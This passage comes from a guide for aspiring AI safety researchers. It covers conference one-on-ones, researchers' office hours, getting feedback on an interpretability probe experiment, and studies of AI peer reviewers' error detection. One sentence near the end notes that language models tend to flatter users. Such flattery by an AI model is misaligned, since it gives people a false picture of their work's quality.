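| **People who hire** | 3 | 6 | 9 (one in three accepts) |
| **Total** | 12 | 24 | 30 |

The first group gets the most time because her research question is the hardest to settle elsewhere. Two of the five may turn out to work on something too distant from hers, and the other three may disagree. People one or two steps ahead of her, such as an engineer who joined a safety team last year, can tell her what they did in the months before they got in, which a director who entered the field ten years ago probably can't. Three meetings with people who hire are enough to get a first idea of what they look for in an application. A learner who has no project yet could give most of the first group's five meetings to the second group.

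Because each pending request blocks a slot, the engineer can't send all 24 at once with proposed times. She can start with 12, one for each slot. If half the recipients accept, she has six meetings and six free slots. At the same rate, six more requests lead to three more meetings, and another three lead to one or two. After three rounds she has sent 21 requests and filled ten or eleven slots. With about nine days of access to the app, she can allow three days for each round and leave the last slot or two for people she hears about at the conference.

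An attendee should discuss her experiment with other researchers before she meets employers. If a researcher points out a flaw on Friday, the attendee can describe the work accurately to an employer on Saturday and avoid making a claim she would have to take back. She should also avoid leaving her most important meeting until Sunday afternoon, when people are often tired.

It helps to leave a gap after each research discussion. One reader of *5-Minute Advice for EA Global* found half an hour rushed and got the most from meetings that ran to about 45 minutes because neither person had to leave. The engineer can keep her own next half-hour free, though she can't control the researcher's calendar. If the meeting ends on time, she can write down the suggested control while she still remembers why it mattered.

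Volunteering at EA Global makes it harder to fit in many one-on-one meetings. Volunteers have 2.5 hours of training beforehand and generally work a shift of four to six hours each day, which is enough time for 8 to 12 half-hour meetings. EA Global recommends volunteering to first-time attendees who don't expect a full calendar, among others. Volunteers must first be admitted as ordinary attendees, so offering to help doesn't improve an application.

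### Many meetings or fewer

*5-Minute Advice for EA Global* tells readers to schedule 20 one-on-ones and calls them ten times as important as talks. Kuhan and AW suggest three to eight hours a day for people who don't know how many they want. Over two days, that is 12 to 32 half-hour meetings, so the engineer's plan is at the bottom of their range. They believe a few exceptional meetings matter most. It makes sense to have many if that is true and nobody can tell in advance which ones will be exceptional.

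The argument is sound if extra meetings are as good as the first ones. Suppose one ordinary meeting in 20 turns out to be exceptional. Twenty meetings then give a 64% chance of at least one exceptional meeting, and 12 give 46%. If better preparation raised the chance for each meeting from 5% to 8%, 12 meetings would give 63%, almost the same as 20 ordinary ones. The 5% and 8% figures are invented, but they show how a small improvement from preparation could make up for having eight fewer meetings.

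Preparation probably helps most with research feedback. Someone who has read a page about the experiment beforehand can discuss its controls immediately instead of spending ten of the 30 minutes learning what it was. A question such as "How did you get your first job in the field?" requires no advance reading, and the twelfth person she asks can still mention a route the first eleven didn't. So the engineer could hold a few well-prepared research meetings and add short career conversations if she has the energy.

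*5-Minute Advice for EA Global* supports both having many meetings and preparing for them. It recommends 1 to 15 hours of work in the week before the conference, including time spent imagining the obvious advice a smart person would give and searching for answers to one's own questions.

A full calendar also leaves less room for unplanned meetings. One reader of the checklist got many ideas during the conference about whom to meet, and needed free time on Sunday to see them. The same reader had often overestimated how many intense conversations they could manage in a row. A commenter on Kuhan and AW's guide counted some chance meetings over a snack or lunch among the most productive, although these varied more than booked ones. Leaving two or three half-hours free each day seems a sensible compromise for a first conference. People who know from experience that they can talk all weekend can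 book more.

Swapcard also lets people book small group meetings. Four learners with the same question about training programmes could see one adviser together, which would save the adviser an hour and a half. Some researchers also hold office hours at the conference, which learners can attend if they get no reply to a meeting request.

### When meetings go badly

Darnell bases her account of bad one-on-ones on survey comments from two years of conferences and on complaints she heard in her job. She says these concern a small minority of meetings, and that her role makes her more likely than most people to hear about bad ones. Learners can use her examples to see what to watch for, but not to estimate how often meetings fail.

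The community health team hears more complaints towards the end of a conference, when people are tired. Darnell thinks an experienced person does more good by holding ten meetings while slightly tired than six at their best, because more people get the advice. But she thinks six may be better if tiredness makes that person far too harsh in some of the ten. A learner who notices that the other person is tired, or who is tired themselves, can say so and suggest a walk or a short call the following week.

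Some people are dismissive. One attendee described a very condescending mentor who used her phone while the attendee was speaking. Darnell suspects that sitting through 25 minutes with somebody uninterested is more frustrating than having a request declined, though she is less sure because she hears mostly from people who had a bad meeting and rarely from people who never got a meeting. Learners can end such a meeting early by thanking the other person after ten minutes and saying they have what they need. Darnell warns that junior people may take a few such meetings as rejection by the whole movement, when the senior people may only have been tired or known little about the question.

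Criticism of a plan or experiment can hurt even when it is right. One attendee got mostly useful feedback, but the other person gave it so aggressively that the attendee needed about 30 minutes to recover, which is another reason for a gap after research meetings. Darnell doesn't want people to hide their doubts, because someone who hears only encouragement may spend many hours on a funding proposal that then fails. She asks critics to criticise the plan, not the person, and to mention what is good about it.

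Pushy career advice is harder to recognise because it often comes from people who mean well. One attendee left a meeting feeling quite a bit worse about their career plans because the other person had mostly tried to change their mind. Someone who met the engineer 20 minutes ago may urge her to resign without asking about her savings or visa. She can ask what evidence would change that person's mind and write down the answer. She doesn't have to decide during the meeting, and Darnell reminds advisers that people often need time to reflect before they change a plan.

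Breaches of professional boundaries are more serious. Attendees reported unnecessary touching, people standing too close, and ambiguous offers of jobs or collaboration from people who were also asking them out. EA Global's code of conduct forbids sexual harassment and any romantic use of the app or scheduled meetings. It also forbids recording people without their permission and misrepresenting one's credentials, which could include calling an evening course a research post.

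Anyone who feels uncomfortable in a meeting can leave without giving a reason. The conference has Community Contact People who deal with such problems, and attendees can also report problems anonymously through the event survey or a form that goes to the community health team. The organisers may warn the person responsible, remove them without a refund or bar them from later events.

### AI safety conferences and machine-learning workshops

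AI safety conferences and machine-learning workshops may not offer the same kind of booking, so learners should ask the organisers before buying a ticket whether attendees can see who else is coming and book each other's time through an app. A networking hour on the programme doesn't guarantee a meeting, because the person the learner came to meet may spend all of it talking to somebody else.

A specialist workshop can be a better place for research feedback, even without a booking system. At an interpretability workshop, almost anyone the engineer meets will understand why she should compare her component with a random one of the same size. Machine-learning workshops usually have poster sessions, where authors stand beside a summary of their paper and answer questions. She could choose three relevant papers a week ahead, email the authors her one-page summary, and ask each for ten minutes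 after the session.

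## Finding and booking researchers' office hours

Learners can also reach researchers between conferences. Some researchers hold office hours every week or month, while others post a booking link and take calls for a few weeks. At conferences, a speaker or mentor may sit at a table and answer questions from anyone who comes.

| | Recurring office hours | Temporary booking link | Conference session |
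|---|---|---|---|
| **Privacy** | Usually private, though some hosts run an open group | Private | Other people listen and ask their own questions |
| **Time per person** | Often 15 to 30 minutes | Up to an hour | A few minutes if the table is full |
| **Sending work ahead** | Depends on the host; some refuse drafts | Often welcome | Rarely possible, though some speakers take questions in advance |

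### Recurring hours

*AI Office Hours* (Shagun, 2025) offers free 15-minute video calls about machine learning. The calls began in August 2025 with four slots a month, and Shagun added two more in January 2026 after an enthusiastic response. Slots open a month ahead and are first come, first served. Callers can ask about research questions, early ideas, study plans and careers, but Shagun won't debug code, review full papers or long drafts, supervise a project or refer anyone for a job. The engineer with the tense experiment could ask which of two controls to run first, if she can describe the experiment in three or four minutes. Shagun's own topics, such as large-scale training and distributed systems, are fairly far from interpretability.

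ML Collective (MLC), a community of machine-learning researchers, lists eight volunteers on its *Machine Learning Office Hours* page who meet people one to one, usually online. Most welcome questions about both research and careers. Their topics include reinforcement learning, information theory and language models, but none mentions alignment or interpretability. They could still tell the engineer whether 40 test sentences are too few, since that is a general question about experiments. Only one host has a booking link labelled "New!", and the latest dated event on the page is from December 2021, so it makes sense to try a host's link before preparing anything.

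In *ML Office Hours, v.2.0*, Eric Jang says that in 2020 he began weekly office hours for machine-learning researchers from non-traditional backgrounds. By his own count he has mentored about 100 people, some of whom got their first job offers in the field with his help. After leaving Google, he widened the scope and asked interested people to fill in a form. It is safest to assume that the weekly hours no longer run, and learners who fill in the form can't be sure when, or whether, they will get a call.

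Lorenz argues in *Enabling more feedback* that independent AI safety researchers miss out on the casual conversations that colleagues have over lunch. Scheduled video calls are a limited substitute because one person typically gives context and the other responds, which leaves little room to explore an idea. A learner who can return to the same host spends less of each call explaining the project, since they can begin where the last call stopped.

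Some recurring hours are group meetings. Softmax, an alignment company, hosts *Alignment Hours*, a monthly gathering for researchers and engineers at its San Francisco office. It could be a good way to meet people who know the field, but a poor setting for going through someone's plots in detail. "Office hours" can also mean career advice. Visitors to the *AI Safety & Biosecurity Career Pivot Office Hours* at Mox, a coworking space in the same city, can expect suggestions for next steps or an introduction, but the hosts don't promise help with research.

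### Temporary booking links

Logan Riggs let people book his interpretability calls for a full hour but was happy for them to use only 15 minutes, so his 20 hours could have gone to anywhere from 20 to 80 people. Callers could interrupt him and steer the conversation, and he suggested setting a five-minute timer and trying to solve the problem on the spot. He ruled out large coding jobs. Anyone unsure whether they were a good fit could message him first. He made the offer for December 2024, so it has almost certainly lapsed.

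By May 2024, Carson Jones had posted an offer of calls about working more effectively, either a single conversation or a series. The offer is presumed closed unless he confirms otherwise. Motivation and procrastination were probably the biggest complaint he heard from researchers. One researcher kept losing focused time to interruptions and changed their work environment to prevent them.

The offer with the longest record comes from Gurkenglas, the mathematics and coding adviser in AISafety.com's directory, *Advisors*. In *Would you like me to debug your math?* (June 2021), he invited people to share their screens while they worked so that he could look for errors and clumsy code. He renewed the offer in January 2025 with *I'm offering free math consultations!*, and the directory still listed him as active in March 2026.

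He says his most useful advice is usually about debuggers, which let a programmer run code one step at a time and inspect the values. This could help the engineer, whose code may be switching off more of the model than she intends. That would explain why some plurals go wrong as well as verb endings. Someone watching her step through the code might notice the bug, whereas a researcher who reads only her summary would assume the code does what she says. But Gurkenglas specialises in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, so she should still ask an interpretability researcher about her controls.

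Several users left very positive comments about him. One had been building a mobile app for 120 days and expected the new debugging habits to save hundreds of hours. These comments are decent evidence that he can help with code, but weaker evidence of how often he does, because people who got little from a free call have less reason to write about it.

AI Plans, which runs an alignment training programme, has its own *Advisors* page with links for booking appointments "as time becomes available". One adviser studies vulnerabilities in AI safety evaluations. Another, Kabir Kumar, co-wrote a course on crosscoders, a tool for comparing the internal activity of different models. That topic is fairly close to the engineer's subject. The appointments may be only for participants in the programme, so an outsider should ask before booking.

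### Conference sessions

EAGxPrague defined office hours at its online talks as a chance to ask the speakers questions. The announcement for one speaker, a consultant, listed four topics he was happy to discuss, including how consultants can do the most good. People registered for a video meeting, and there were no private slots to book. A topic list like this helps learners decide whether to attend, but they can't tell from it how many others will come.

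The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, used to call its mentoring sessions office hours and now calls them Mentoring Chats. In 2025, ICLR held two 45-minute sessions over lunch on each day of the main conference, with a mentor leading each round table. A bell rang after about 22 minutes to signal that it was time to change tables or topics. With seven learners at a table, each would have about three minutes before the bell. That is enough time to ask what to read before starting on a topic, but not to resolve a dispute about an experimental control. Listening to the other six may be worthwhile when the subject is careers, because people often have similar questions about doctoral programmes and first jobs.

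Some speakers take questions before their office hours. During his talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda asked the audience to post theirs in the online discussion for his office hours so he wouldn't have to remember them. Posting questions also helps learners who are shy about speaking in front of a group.

Attendees can hold office hours without help from the organisers. In a discussion thread about EA Global events, one person described writing their name on a piece of paper at EAGxBerlin and sitting in one place for two hours to talk with people who came past. They also told people in the event app that they could talk then, instead of or in addition to having a one-on-one. A learner whose meeting request gets no answer could suggest this to a busy researcher. The researcher wouldn't have to schedule another meeting, and the learner could come back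 later if someone else was already there.

### Why hosts offer calls and why they stop

Shagun had gained a lot from mentors and colleagues, and thinks a short conversation at the right time can save weeks of confusion. Jones enjoyed these conversations and needed practice because he hoped to become good enough to earn money from them. Gurkenglas thought he might learn some engineering from the people he helped.

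Some hosts also want to recruit. A friend of Riggs added his own invitation to the same offer, addressed to anyone interested in automating alignment research, and said openly that he was looking for co-founders. A learner can enjoy such a conversation and still discount the host's opinion on whether to leave their job.

Most of these motives depend on the host's circumstances. Riggs, who offered his calls while burnt out on coding, would presumably have less time for them once he recovered. Kyunghyun Cho, in *Office Hour Request*, offered two half-hour slots a week to organisations without their own machine-learning experts. He paused them after two and a half years because he was spending more time with people in person at New York University and at the biotechnology group Prescient Design. If he never missed a week, he had given about 130 hours by then. The software company Voxel51 also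 paused its weekly *Virtual Open Office Hours with Professor Jason Corso*. Offers like these end when the host stops, whereas a career service can replace an adviser who leaves.

A call also takes longer than its slot. If a researcher spends 20 minutes reading a draft, an hour talking and 20 minutes getting back into their own work, six calls a week would take ten hours, a quarter of a normal working week. Hosts who refuse drafts or limit calls to 15 minutes can keep holding office hours for longer.

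Public booking links also bring in people whose questions the host can't predict. *[Weekly Event] Alignment Researcher Coffee Time (in Walled Garden)*, an older online group call, was open by default only to members of the Alignment Forum (a site for technical posts) and people they invited. Its organiser didn't want the group to explain the basic case for AI risk again every week, but he welcomed people who had read some of the posts and were starting to understand the field. Shagun uses a sign-up form and opens slots only a month ahead to prevent spam and repeat bookings. Researchers can also write down their usual answers once, and *AGI safety career advice* collects the advice one researcher gave most often. Anyone hoping to talk to a researcher who has written a similar piece should read that piece first.

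Some hosts want more bookings than they get. Gurkenglas got five meetings from about 280 views of his 2021 post, and in 2025 he wrote that he wished his schedule were full. One commenter thought the newer post was confusing and didn't make clear whom it was for. Someone who had already worked with him said they probably wouldn't have booked from the 2021 post alone, because it is hard to approach a stranger and they wouldn't have known what they were missing. Learners may therefore find less famous hosts much easier to reach, and they can believe hosts like Riggs who ask people to have a low bar for booking.

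### Checking the offer and the host

A learner should first look for the date of the offer, then check the booking page for free times in the next month. If there are none, the host may be popular or may have left the field, so the learner should also check whether the host has posted anything recently. Old comments can wrongly suggest that a host is available or unavailable. Gurkenglas was still willing to take calls when a reader publicly asked him, but he only posted his answer a year later, when he realised that the silence might have put people off.

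A short message usually settles the matter:

> Hi, I found your January 2025 offer of free calls. Are you still taking them? I'd like to check whether my code switches off only the intended part of the model. I can share my screen, and 30 minutes would be plenty.

The host can answer yes or no without reading anything else, or point out that the question needs someone with different skills.

The learner can check whether a host knows the relevant subfield by reading the summaries of the host's two or three latest papers or posts. The engineer would look for experiments on the inside of language models, ideally ones in which the researcher switched off a component and measured the effect. An excellent researcher who trains robots may not know the usual controls for this work. Knowing the subfield matters more than seniority, because a doctoral student who recently ran a similar experiment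 may remember a pitfall that a professor never encountered.

It also helps to ask a host only for advice they can support. Heaton (2018), who worked in software, noticed in *Lessons from my first 20 office hours* that a bad book recommendation would waste about twenty dollars or two hours, but wrongly telling someone to move to San Francisco would do far more harm. He avoided commenting on industry trends and tried not to pass on third-hand advice he had no evidence for. Not every host is this careful, so if an interpretability researcher tells the engineer to resign, she can ask how many people they have seen make that move and what happened to them.

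### Booking, sending work and cancelling

The learner should choose the shortest slot that fits the question and check the time zone, since 16:00 for a host in California can be midnight in London. If the form has a box for the topic, the question is more useful there than a long account of the learner's background.

When a host welcomes material, sending it two or three days ahead is reasonable. The engineer could send a short project summary and put her question in the first line of the email, in case the host has only a minute to read it. She should open the link in a private browser window to check that it works for someone who isn't logged in to her account. If the host doesn't take drafts, the engineer can have one plot ready to show on her screen.

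MLC reminds people that its volunteers give up part of their day for each booking. After booking, people receive an email with links to cancel or reschedule, but MLC leaves reminders to them. Jones told people they could cancel if they changed their minds. Early notice matters most when places are few. Missing a call with Shagun wastes a sixth of that month's slots, while cancelling a week earlier gives another learner time to take the place.

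If the engineer finds the bug in her code the evening before the call, she can write to the host, say what it was, and ask whether they would rather cancel or spend 15 minutes on her next question.

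## Getting research feedback from a short conversation

Suppose Priya, the interpretability researcher the engineer wrote to before the conference, has agreed to a half-hour meeting. Priya can't check four months of work in that time, so the engineer should ask about the parts an expert can judge quickly.

### What a researcher can judge in half an hour

Experts can answer some questions quickly because they did the slow work years ago. Priya has read hundreds of papers on language models, and she may remember within a minute a paper in which another group looked for tense in a similar model. The engineer could search for a week without finding it, because the paper may use a different term for the idea.

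Priya can also judge whether the question matters, for instance by asking what anyone would do differently if the answer were yes. Beginners often judge this poorly. In his guide *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Nanda warns that new researchers often become convinced of a direction well before they learn to doubt a bad one. He also tells them to spend their first weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days, without worrying about finding the best problem. Someone on a three-day practice project doesn't need to ask whether the question matters, but the engineer should, because she has spent four months on hers.

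Priya can notice a missing baseline, which is the score a much simpler method would get on the same task, from just a description of the experiment. She can also suggest the next experiment, often by asking "why" once more than the engineer did. If the engineer says verb endings go wrong when the component is off because it tracks tense, she can ask why some plurals go wrong as well. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *Common advice #3* that two whys are usually enough for a blog post, and three for the core ideas of a paper one hopes to build on.

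Code is much harder to judge. The mistake could be in any of 800 lines, and Priya can't read them while holding a conversation. Reviewers often skip the code even when they have weeks. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate human and AI reviewers' criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One scientist was impressed that an AI reviewer had opened a paper's code, and admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes so long. The scientists spent 469 hours on 109 assessments, more than four hours each, just to judge other reviewers' comments.

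A long proof has the same problem, but an expert can test its claims on a small example. If a learner has invented a measure of the distance between two models, Priya can ask whether the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. If it doesn't, the measure is not a true distance, though passing this test proves very little. In *My most common advice for junior researchers* (2026), Chan recommends that people try such examples themselves. He thinks that working through the code on a tiny example would have caught maybe half the bugs students brought to his office hours when he taught on an introductory AI course.

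Priya can't judge the engineer's general ability either. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Chan argues that it is very hard to tell whether someone could become a great safety researcher, and lists first impressions at conferences among the unreliable methods. One commenter on the post basically never forms a confident negative view of someone's competence from a single interaction, and thinks people may change a lot within a year or two. If the engineer asks "Do you think I'm good enough?", Priya's answer will depend heavily on how well the engineer talks.

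### A one-page summary

The engineer should send Priya one page with her claim, method, main result and biggest doubt. The claim should come first because a busy reader may stop at any point, as Nanda told 80,000 Hours when discussing emails to strangers.

Many drafts leave out the claim. In *Common research advice #2*, Chan writes that when he reads a junior colleague's section of many paragraphs and five to ten figures, he often can't tell what the point is. When he asks, the colleague gives him a clear, short answer. Around half the people he talks to already knew their point but hadn't written it down. An unaffiliated learner can get the same benefit by explaining the project aloud to a friend and writing down the first sentence the friend understands.

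Since the last conference, the engineer has added a second test of her idea. She recorded the component's activations, the numbers it produces while the model processes a sentence, and trained a classifier to work out the tense from them. Researchers call such a classifier a probe. Nanda, in the same interview with 80,000 Hours, called probes a simple, boring technique that actually works, so this is a realistic project for a beginner. Her summary might read:

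> I claim that one component of a small language model tracks whether a sentence is in the past tense. I trained a classifier on the component's activations and tested it on 200 new sentences from novels, 176 in the past tense and 24 in the present. It got 182 right (91%). My greatest worry is that the component may handle grammar in general, because switching it off also breaks some plurals.

Her doubt is reasonable, but the result has a more basic problem, which Priya can see only because the engineer wrote down how many sentences were in each tense. Chan advises researchers to give readers enough information to run quick sanity checks, including examples of the data. If the engineer had just written "91% accuracy on held-out sentences", she would have sounded more professional, but Priya couldn't have spotted the problem.

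### What the 91% means

Most novels use the past tense, so 88% of the test sentences do too. A program that always answered "past", without using the activations, would get 176 of the 200 right, six fewer than the classifier did.

The engineer can calculate a 95% interval for her score to judge whether a difference of six sentences is meaningful. The standard error of a proportion is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of test items. Here it is the square root of 0.91 × 0.09 / 200, or about 0.020. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.040, so the interval runs from about 87% to 95%. Roughly, these are the true accuracies that fit her result. The interval includes 88%, so her score doesn't show that the classifier is more accurate than a program that always outputs "past".

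It doesn't show that the classifier has learned nothing, either, because very different classifiers could all get 182 sentences right. The first three rows of this table show possible versions of her classifier, and the last column averages the accuracy on present-tense sentences with the accuracy on past-tense ones.

| | Present-tense sentences right (of 24) | Past-tense sentences wrong (of 176) | Overall score | Average of the two accuracies |
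|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rarely answers "present"** | 6 | 0 | 91% | 62.5% |
| **Sometimes answers "present"** | 12 | 6 | 91% | 73.3% |
| **Often answers "present"** | 20 | 14 | 91% | 87.7% |
| **Always answers "past"** | 0 | 0 | 88% | 50.0% |

The classifier in the third row has clearly learned something about tense, though its overall score is the same as the others'. The engineer already has the data, so she can find out in ten minutes which row is closest to hers. She could then collect a new test set with 100 sentences in each tense, where always guessing the same tense would score 50%. If she instead kept the old mix of sentences and still scored 91%, she would need about 350 sentences to bring the bottom of the interval up to 88%.

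A good score on the balanced set still wouldn't establish her claim, because information about tense may be present throughout the model. Here too, she needs to train the same classifier on random components for comparison.

### Questions that Priya can answer

If the engineer sends her page and asks "Any thoughts?", Priya has to guess what kind of feedback would help. Priya might recommend a larger model, mention a paper on plurals or say that the plots need bigger labels. All of this could be right, and the half-hour could still end before anyone mentioned the 176 sentences.

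The engineer could ask this instead:

> What is the simplest method that would also score about 91% on this test set?

Priya looks at the two class sizes and answers that always saying "past" would score 88%. The engineer didn't need to know about the flaw to ask a question that exposed it. The same question is useful for almost any score, and a learner who tries to answer it alone the evening before a meeting may not need to ask anyone else.

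Two more questions, both of which Priya can answer from the page, are enough for half an hour. The first, "Has anyone already looked for tense in a model this size?", draws on her reading. With the second, "Which one experiment would best separate tense from grammar in general?", she has to choose, which is more useful than an unranked list of eight experiments.

### Whether a language model should check the work first

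Language models cost little and are available at any hour, so it makes sense to use them before an expert if they find real mistakes. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested this by inserting 180 errors into 15 recent machine-learning papers. The errors included wrong numbers, faulty equations, misdescribed citations and contradictions between parts of a paper. They then had each AI system review the papers twice, once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with detailed instructions, and counted how many errors it found.

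| | Errors found, one-sentence request | Errors found, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 64% | 81% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 44% | 72% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, with tools to run programs** | 34% | 73% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 11% | 51% |

So "Any thoughts?" is a poor question for a model as well. In Claude Code's output on a parallel set of astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues found that it had read each paper and replied when given the short request, but had also written and run 21 longer scripts to check the papers' claims when given the detailed instructions. Few learners will want to write those instructions, which were 978 lines long, but GPT-5.5 still found 76% of the errors in the machine-learning papers with a concise version.

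These rates come from 15 short papers, and other language models did most of the scoring. Newer models may do better. The larger limitation for the engineer is that Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test whether the systems notice missing controls or can tell whether a result is new or important. A model with a high score on this benchmark could confirm that 182 out of 200 is 91% but fail to point out that a simple baseline reaches 88%.

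If a model finds no mistakes in a draft, that is fairly weak evidence that the draft is correct. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had inserted into papers, so it would miss two of five such mistakes on average. The checker also reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. People confirmed 263 of these but considered only 86 substantial. A learner can expect perhaps one in four reported mistakes to matter, and it isn't worth spending a week on the rest.

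Mathematical objections need the most care. Across the stronger systems in the machine-learning test, Zubeldia and colleagues found that 67% of the flags about mathematics in unaltered papers were false, compared with 3% of those about general issues. A beginner may well believe a confident objection to a correct equation and change the equation. It is safer to put numbers into both versions and see which one holds.

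The scientists who worked with Kim and colleagues had similar complaints. They judged 82% to 86% of the AI systems' criticisms correct, compared with 92% for each paper's best human reviewer. In 37 comments, they objected that an AI review had listed something as missing when it was in the paper. One AI review criticized a study of air pollution for ignoring a known bias, although the paper had seven lines and an equation correcting it. The engineer can catch this kind of mistake by searching her own draft.

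Their most frequent complaint was that the AI systems lacked knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to repeat its analysis. A physicist replied that CERN, which ran the experiment, keeps that material internally and nobody expects the authors to release it. Priya knows the norms in interpretability, such as which controls reviewers now insist on.

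However, the scientists often praised the systems for checking statistics and reading code, which Priya has no time to do in half an hour. The study covered physics, biology and medicine, so the balance may differ in machine learning, but a model and an expert will probably still find different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that human and AI reviewers mostly flagged different paragraphs of the same papers.

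People who receive AI feedback don't always use it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomly chose about half of 31,020 preprints and emailed their authors comments from a language model. Over the next month, those authors posted 12.55% more revised versions than the others did, but very few in either group revised anything, so the increase amounts to one extra revision for every 200 papers. The effect was clear among early-career authors but not among established ones, which fits the idea that people with fewer colleagues gain more. Wang and colleagues used models from early 2024, wrote to people who hadn't asked for help, and counted revisions without measuring whether the papers improved. Their result is therefore weak evidence about learners who want criticism and intend to act on it.

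On this evidence, the engineer should have a model check her work before Priya sees it. In an hour, she can give it the draft, the code and the test data, and ask it to recompute every number, compare the code with the written method and name the simplest approach that would get the same score. Because models tend to flatter the user, Nanda suggests telling the model that someone else wrote the work and asking for help giving that person direct criticism. In September 2025, he thought that models often beat novices but struggled to beat experts, and he expected his advice on using them to go out of date fast.

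She shouldn't wait for the model to stop producing objections, because it may never stop. If she can't settle one herself, she can make it one of her questions for Priya.

### During the call

The engineer could plan the half-hour like this:

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| **0–3** | The engineer states the claim, the main result and her first question |
| **3–8** | Priya asks about anything she didn't understand |
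| **8–18** | They discuss the first question |
| **18–26** | They discuss the other two |
| **26–30** | The engineer repeats the advice in her own words and asks who else she should talk to |

She needs the first three minutes even though Priya has the page, because Priya may have read it four days ago, between two other meetings. *Tips On Empirical Research Slides*, by Chua and Hughes, gives similar advice for weekly meetings with a mentor. Both researchers learned to present their work as mentees, and they recommend opening with a slide that recaps the last meeting, because mentors manage several projects and need reminding.

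If Priya finds a serious problem in the fifth minute, the plan has worked and the engineer can drop it. There is no point in asking which experiment comes next if the present one doesn't support any conclusion. In a 15-minute call, the engineer should ask only her first question.

The engineer should take notes and, if she types them, tell Priya, so that it doesn't look as if she is answering email. For each suggestion, she should note what to do, why, and which result would change her claim. A note like "Try random components" is hard to act on three weeks later. A fuller note describes an experiment she can run, such as "Train the same classifier on five random components, because tense may be everywhere; if they also score about 90%, drop the claim." If she can't fill in the reason, she should ask for it before the call ends. She should also keep Priya's words separate from her own conclusions,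 because by the evening she could remember "I'd be a bit worried about the test set" as "Priya says it's all wrong."

Repeating the advice at the end catches misunderstandings. The engineer might say she will collect 500 more sentences from novels, and Priya can then explain that collecting more sentences with the same imbalance is an inefficient way to answer the question.

### Reporting what changed

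A short thank-you the same day is polite. The more useful message comes after the engineer has run the experiment:

> Hi Priya, I tried the test set you suggested, with equal numbers of past- and present-tense sentences. The classifier's score fell from 91% to 68%, and classifiers trained on five random components averaged 66%, so I've dropped the claim that this component is special. I haven't tried the larger model you mentioned, because I want to understand the plurals first.

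Priya learns how the experiment came out and that her suggestion was worth making. She may also notice something in the new numbers and reply with one line that saves another week. The engineer mentions the advice she didn't follow, so Priya doesn't have to wonder whether the engineer forgot it. If the engineer wants a second call later, she now has a better reason to ask than she had the first time.

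Writing this message also helps the engineer judge whether the first call was useful. If she can't name anything she has changed after two weeks, either the advice was vague or she hasn't acted on it, and she should find out which before booking a call with someone else.

### When the feedback is misleading

Priya may say "This is really nice work" because the work is good, or because she is kind and short of time. Polite praise is usually general enough to fit any project. The engineer can ask what a hostile reviewer would attack first, which lets Priya criticise the work without seeming to criticise the engineer. The engineer can also ask whether Priya would rely on the result in her own research and, if she hesitates, what is missing. Learners have a particular reason to distrust comfortable feedback, because, as Nanda writes in *My research process*, being too little sceptical just feels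 like doing research.

Experts also comment on matters outside their subfield, often without noticing. Priya might say that linguists settled the relation between tense and verb endings long ago, and sound as confident as she does about controls. The engineer can ask whether Priya has worked on that herself and, if not, where she read it. Most people answer honestly. General points about sample size or baselines are still worth taking. But an objection such as "nobody will believe this on a model that small" depends on what interpretability researchers accept, so the engineer should check it with one of them before she rents a bigger computer.

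Sometimes the researcher reacts to the pitch instead of the data. The engineer tells a good story about models that learn grammar as children do, and the researcher gets excited about the comparison. A bad pitch can do equal harm if the researcher rejects an idea the engineer never had. In both cases the researcher hardly mentions the data. The engineer can show one plot, explain the axes and ask "What would you conclude from this?" before she gives her own interpretation. If the researcher concludes something weaker than the engineer did, part of the engineer's conclusion came from her story and not from the plot. Asking the researcher to restate the claim in a sentence will show whether she has understood it.

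It's also normal for two experts to give different advice, and often they don't disagree. Kim and colleagues found that only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review of the same paper. If Priya worries about the test set and a second researcher, Tom, worries about the plurals, both may be right. Tom may not have mentioned the test set, but that doesn't mean he approved of it, so the engineer can ask him about it directly.

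Experts also disagree with each other, more often about how significant a criticism is than about whether it is correct. In a study by Kim and colleagues, two scientists rating the same criticism agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct and 60% of the time on how significant it was. Part of that gap arises because most of the criticisms were correct and there were three levels of significance to choose from. A measure that corrects for chance agreement still shows a clear difference, with 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. Overall verdicts vary even more. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same sample of submissions, and each time one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

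The engineer should therefore work out what kind of disagreement she has. Suppose Priya expects the classifier to fail on a balanced test set and Tom expects it to do well. The engineer can run that test this weekend, while asking a third expert would only give her another guess. If both accept the result but Priya finds tense dull and Tom finds it fascinating, no experiment will settle the matter. She can ask each of them what they would work on in her place and why, then follow the advice whose reasons fit what she is trying to learn. Splitting the project between tense and whatever Priya prefers would probably leave her with two unfinished experiments.

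## Turning career advice into a decision

The engineer dropped her claim about tense after Priya's test, but she can't run an experiment on a language model to decide whether to leave her job and do research full time. She can ask a career adviser, people who hire and a few friends, but each may give her a different answer.

### What to bring to the conversation

An adviser who hears "Should I go into alignment?" has to spend half the call finding out what the person is choosing between. In *#75* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Hutchinson, Wiblin and colleagues, 2020), Michelle Hutchinson, then head of advising, says she usually tried to leave people with a ranked list of options. Some advisees expected her to know what they should do, but she says she didn't.

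The engineer could send this before the call:

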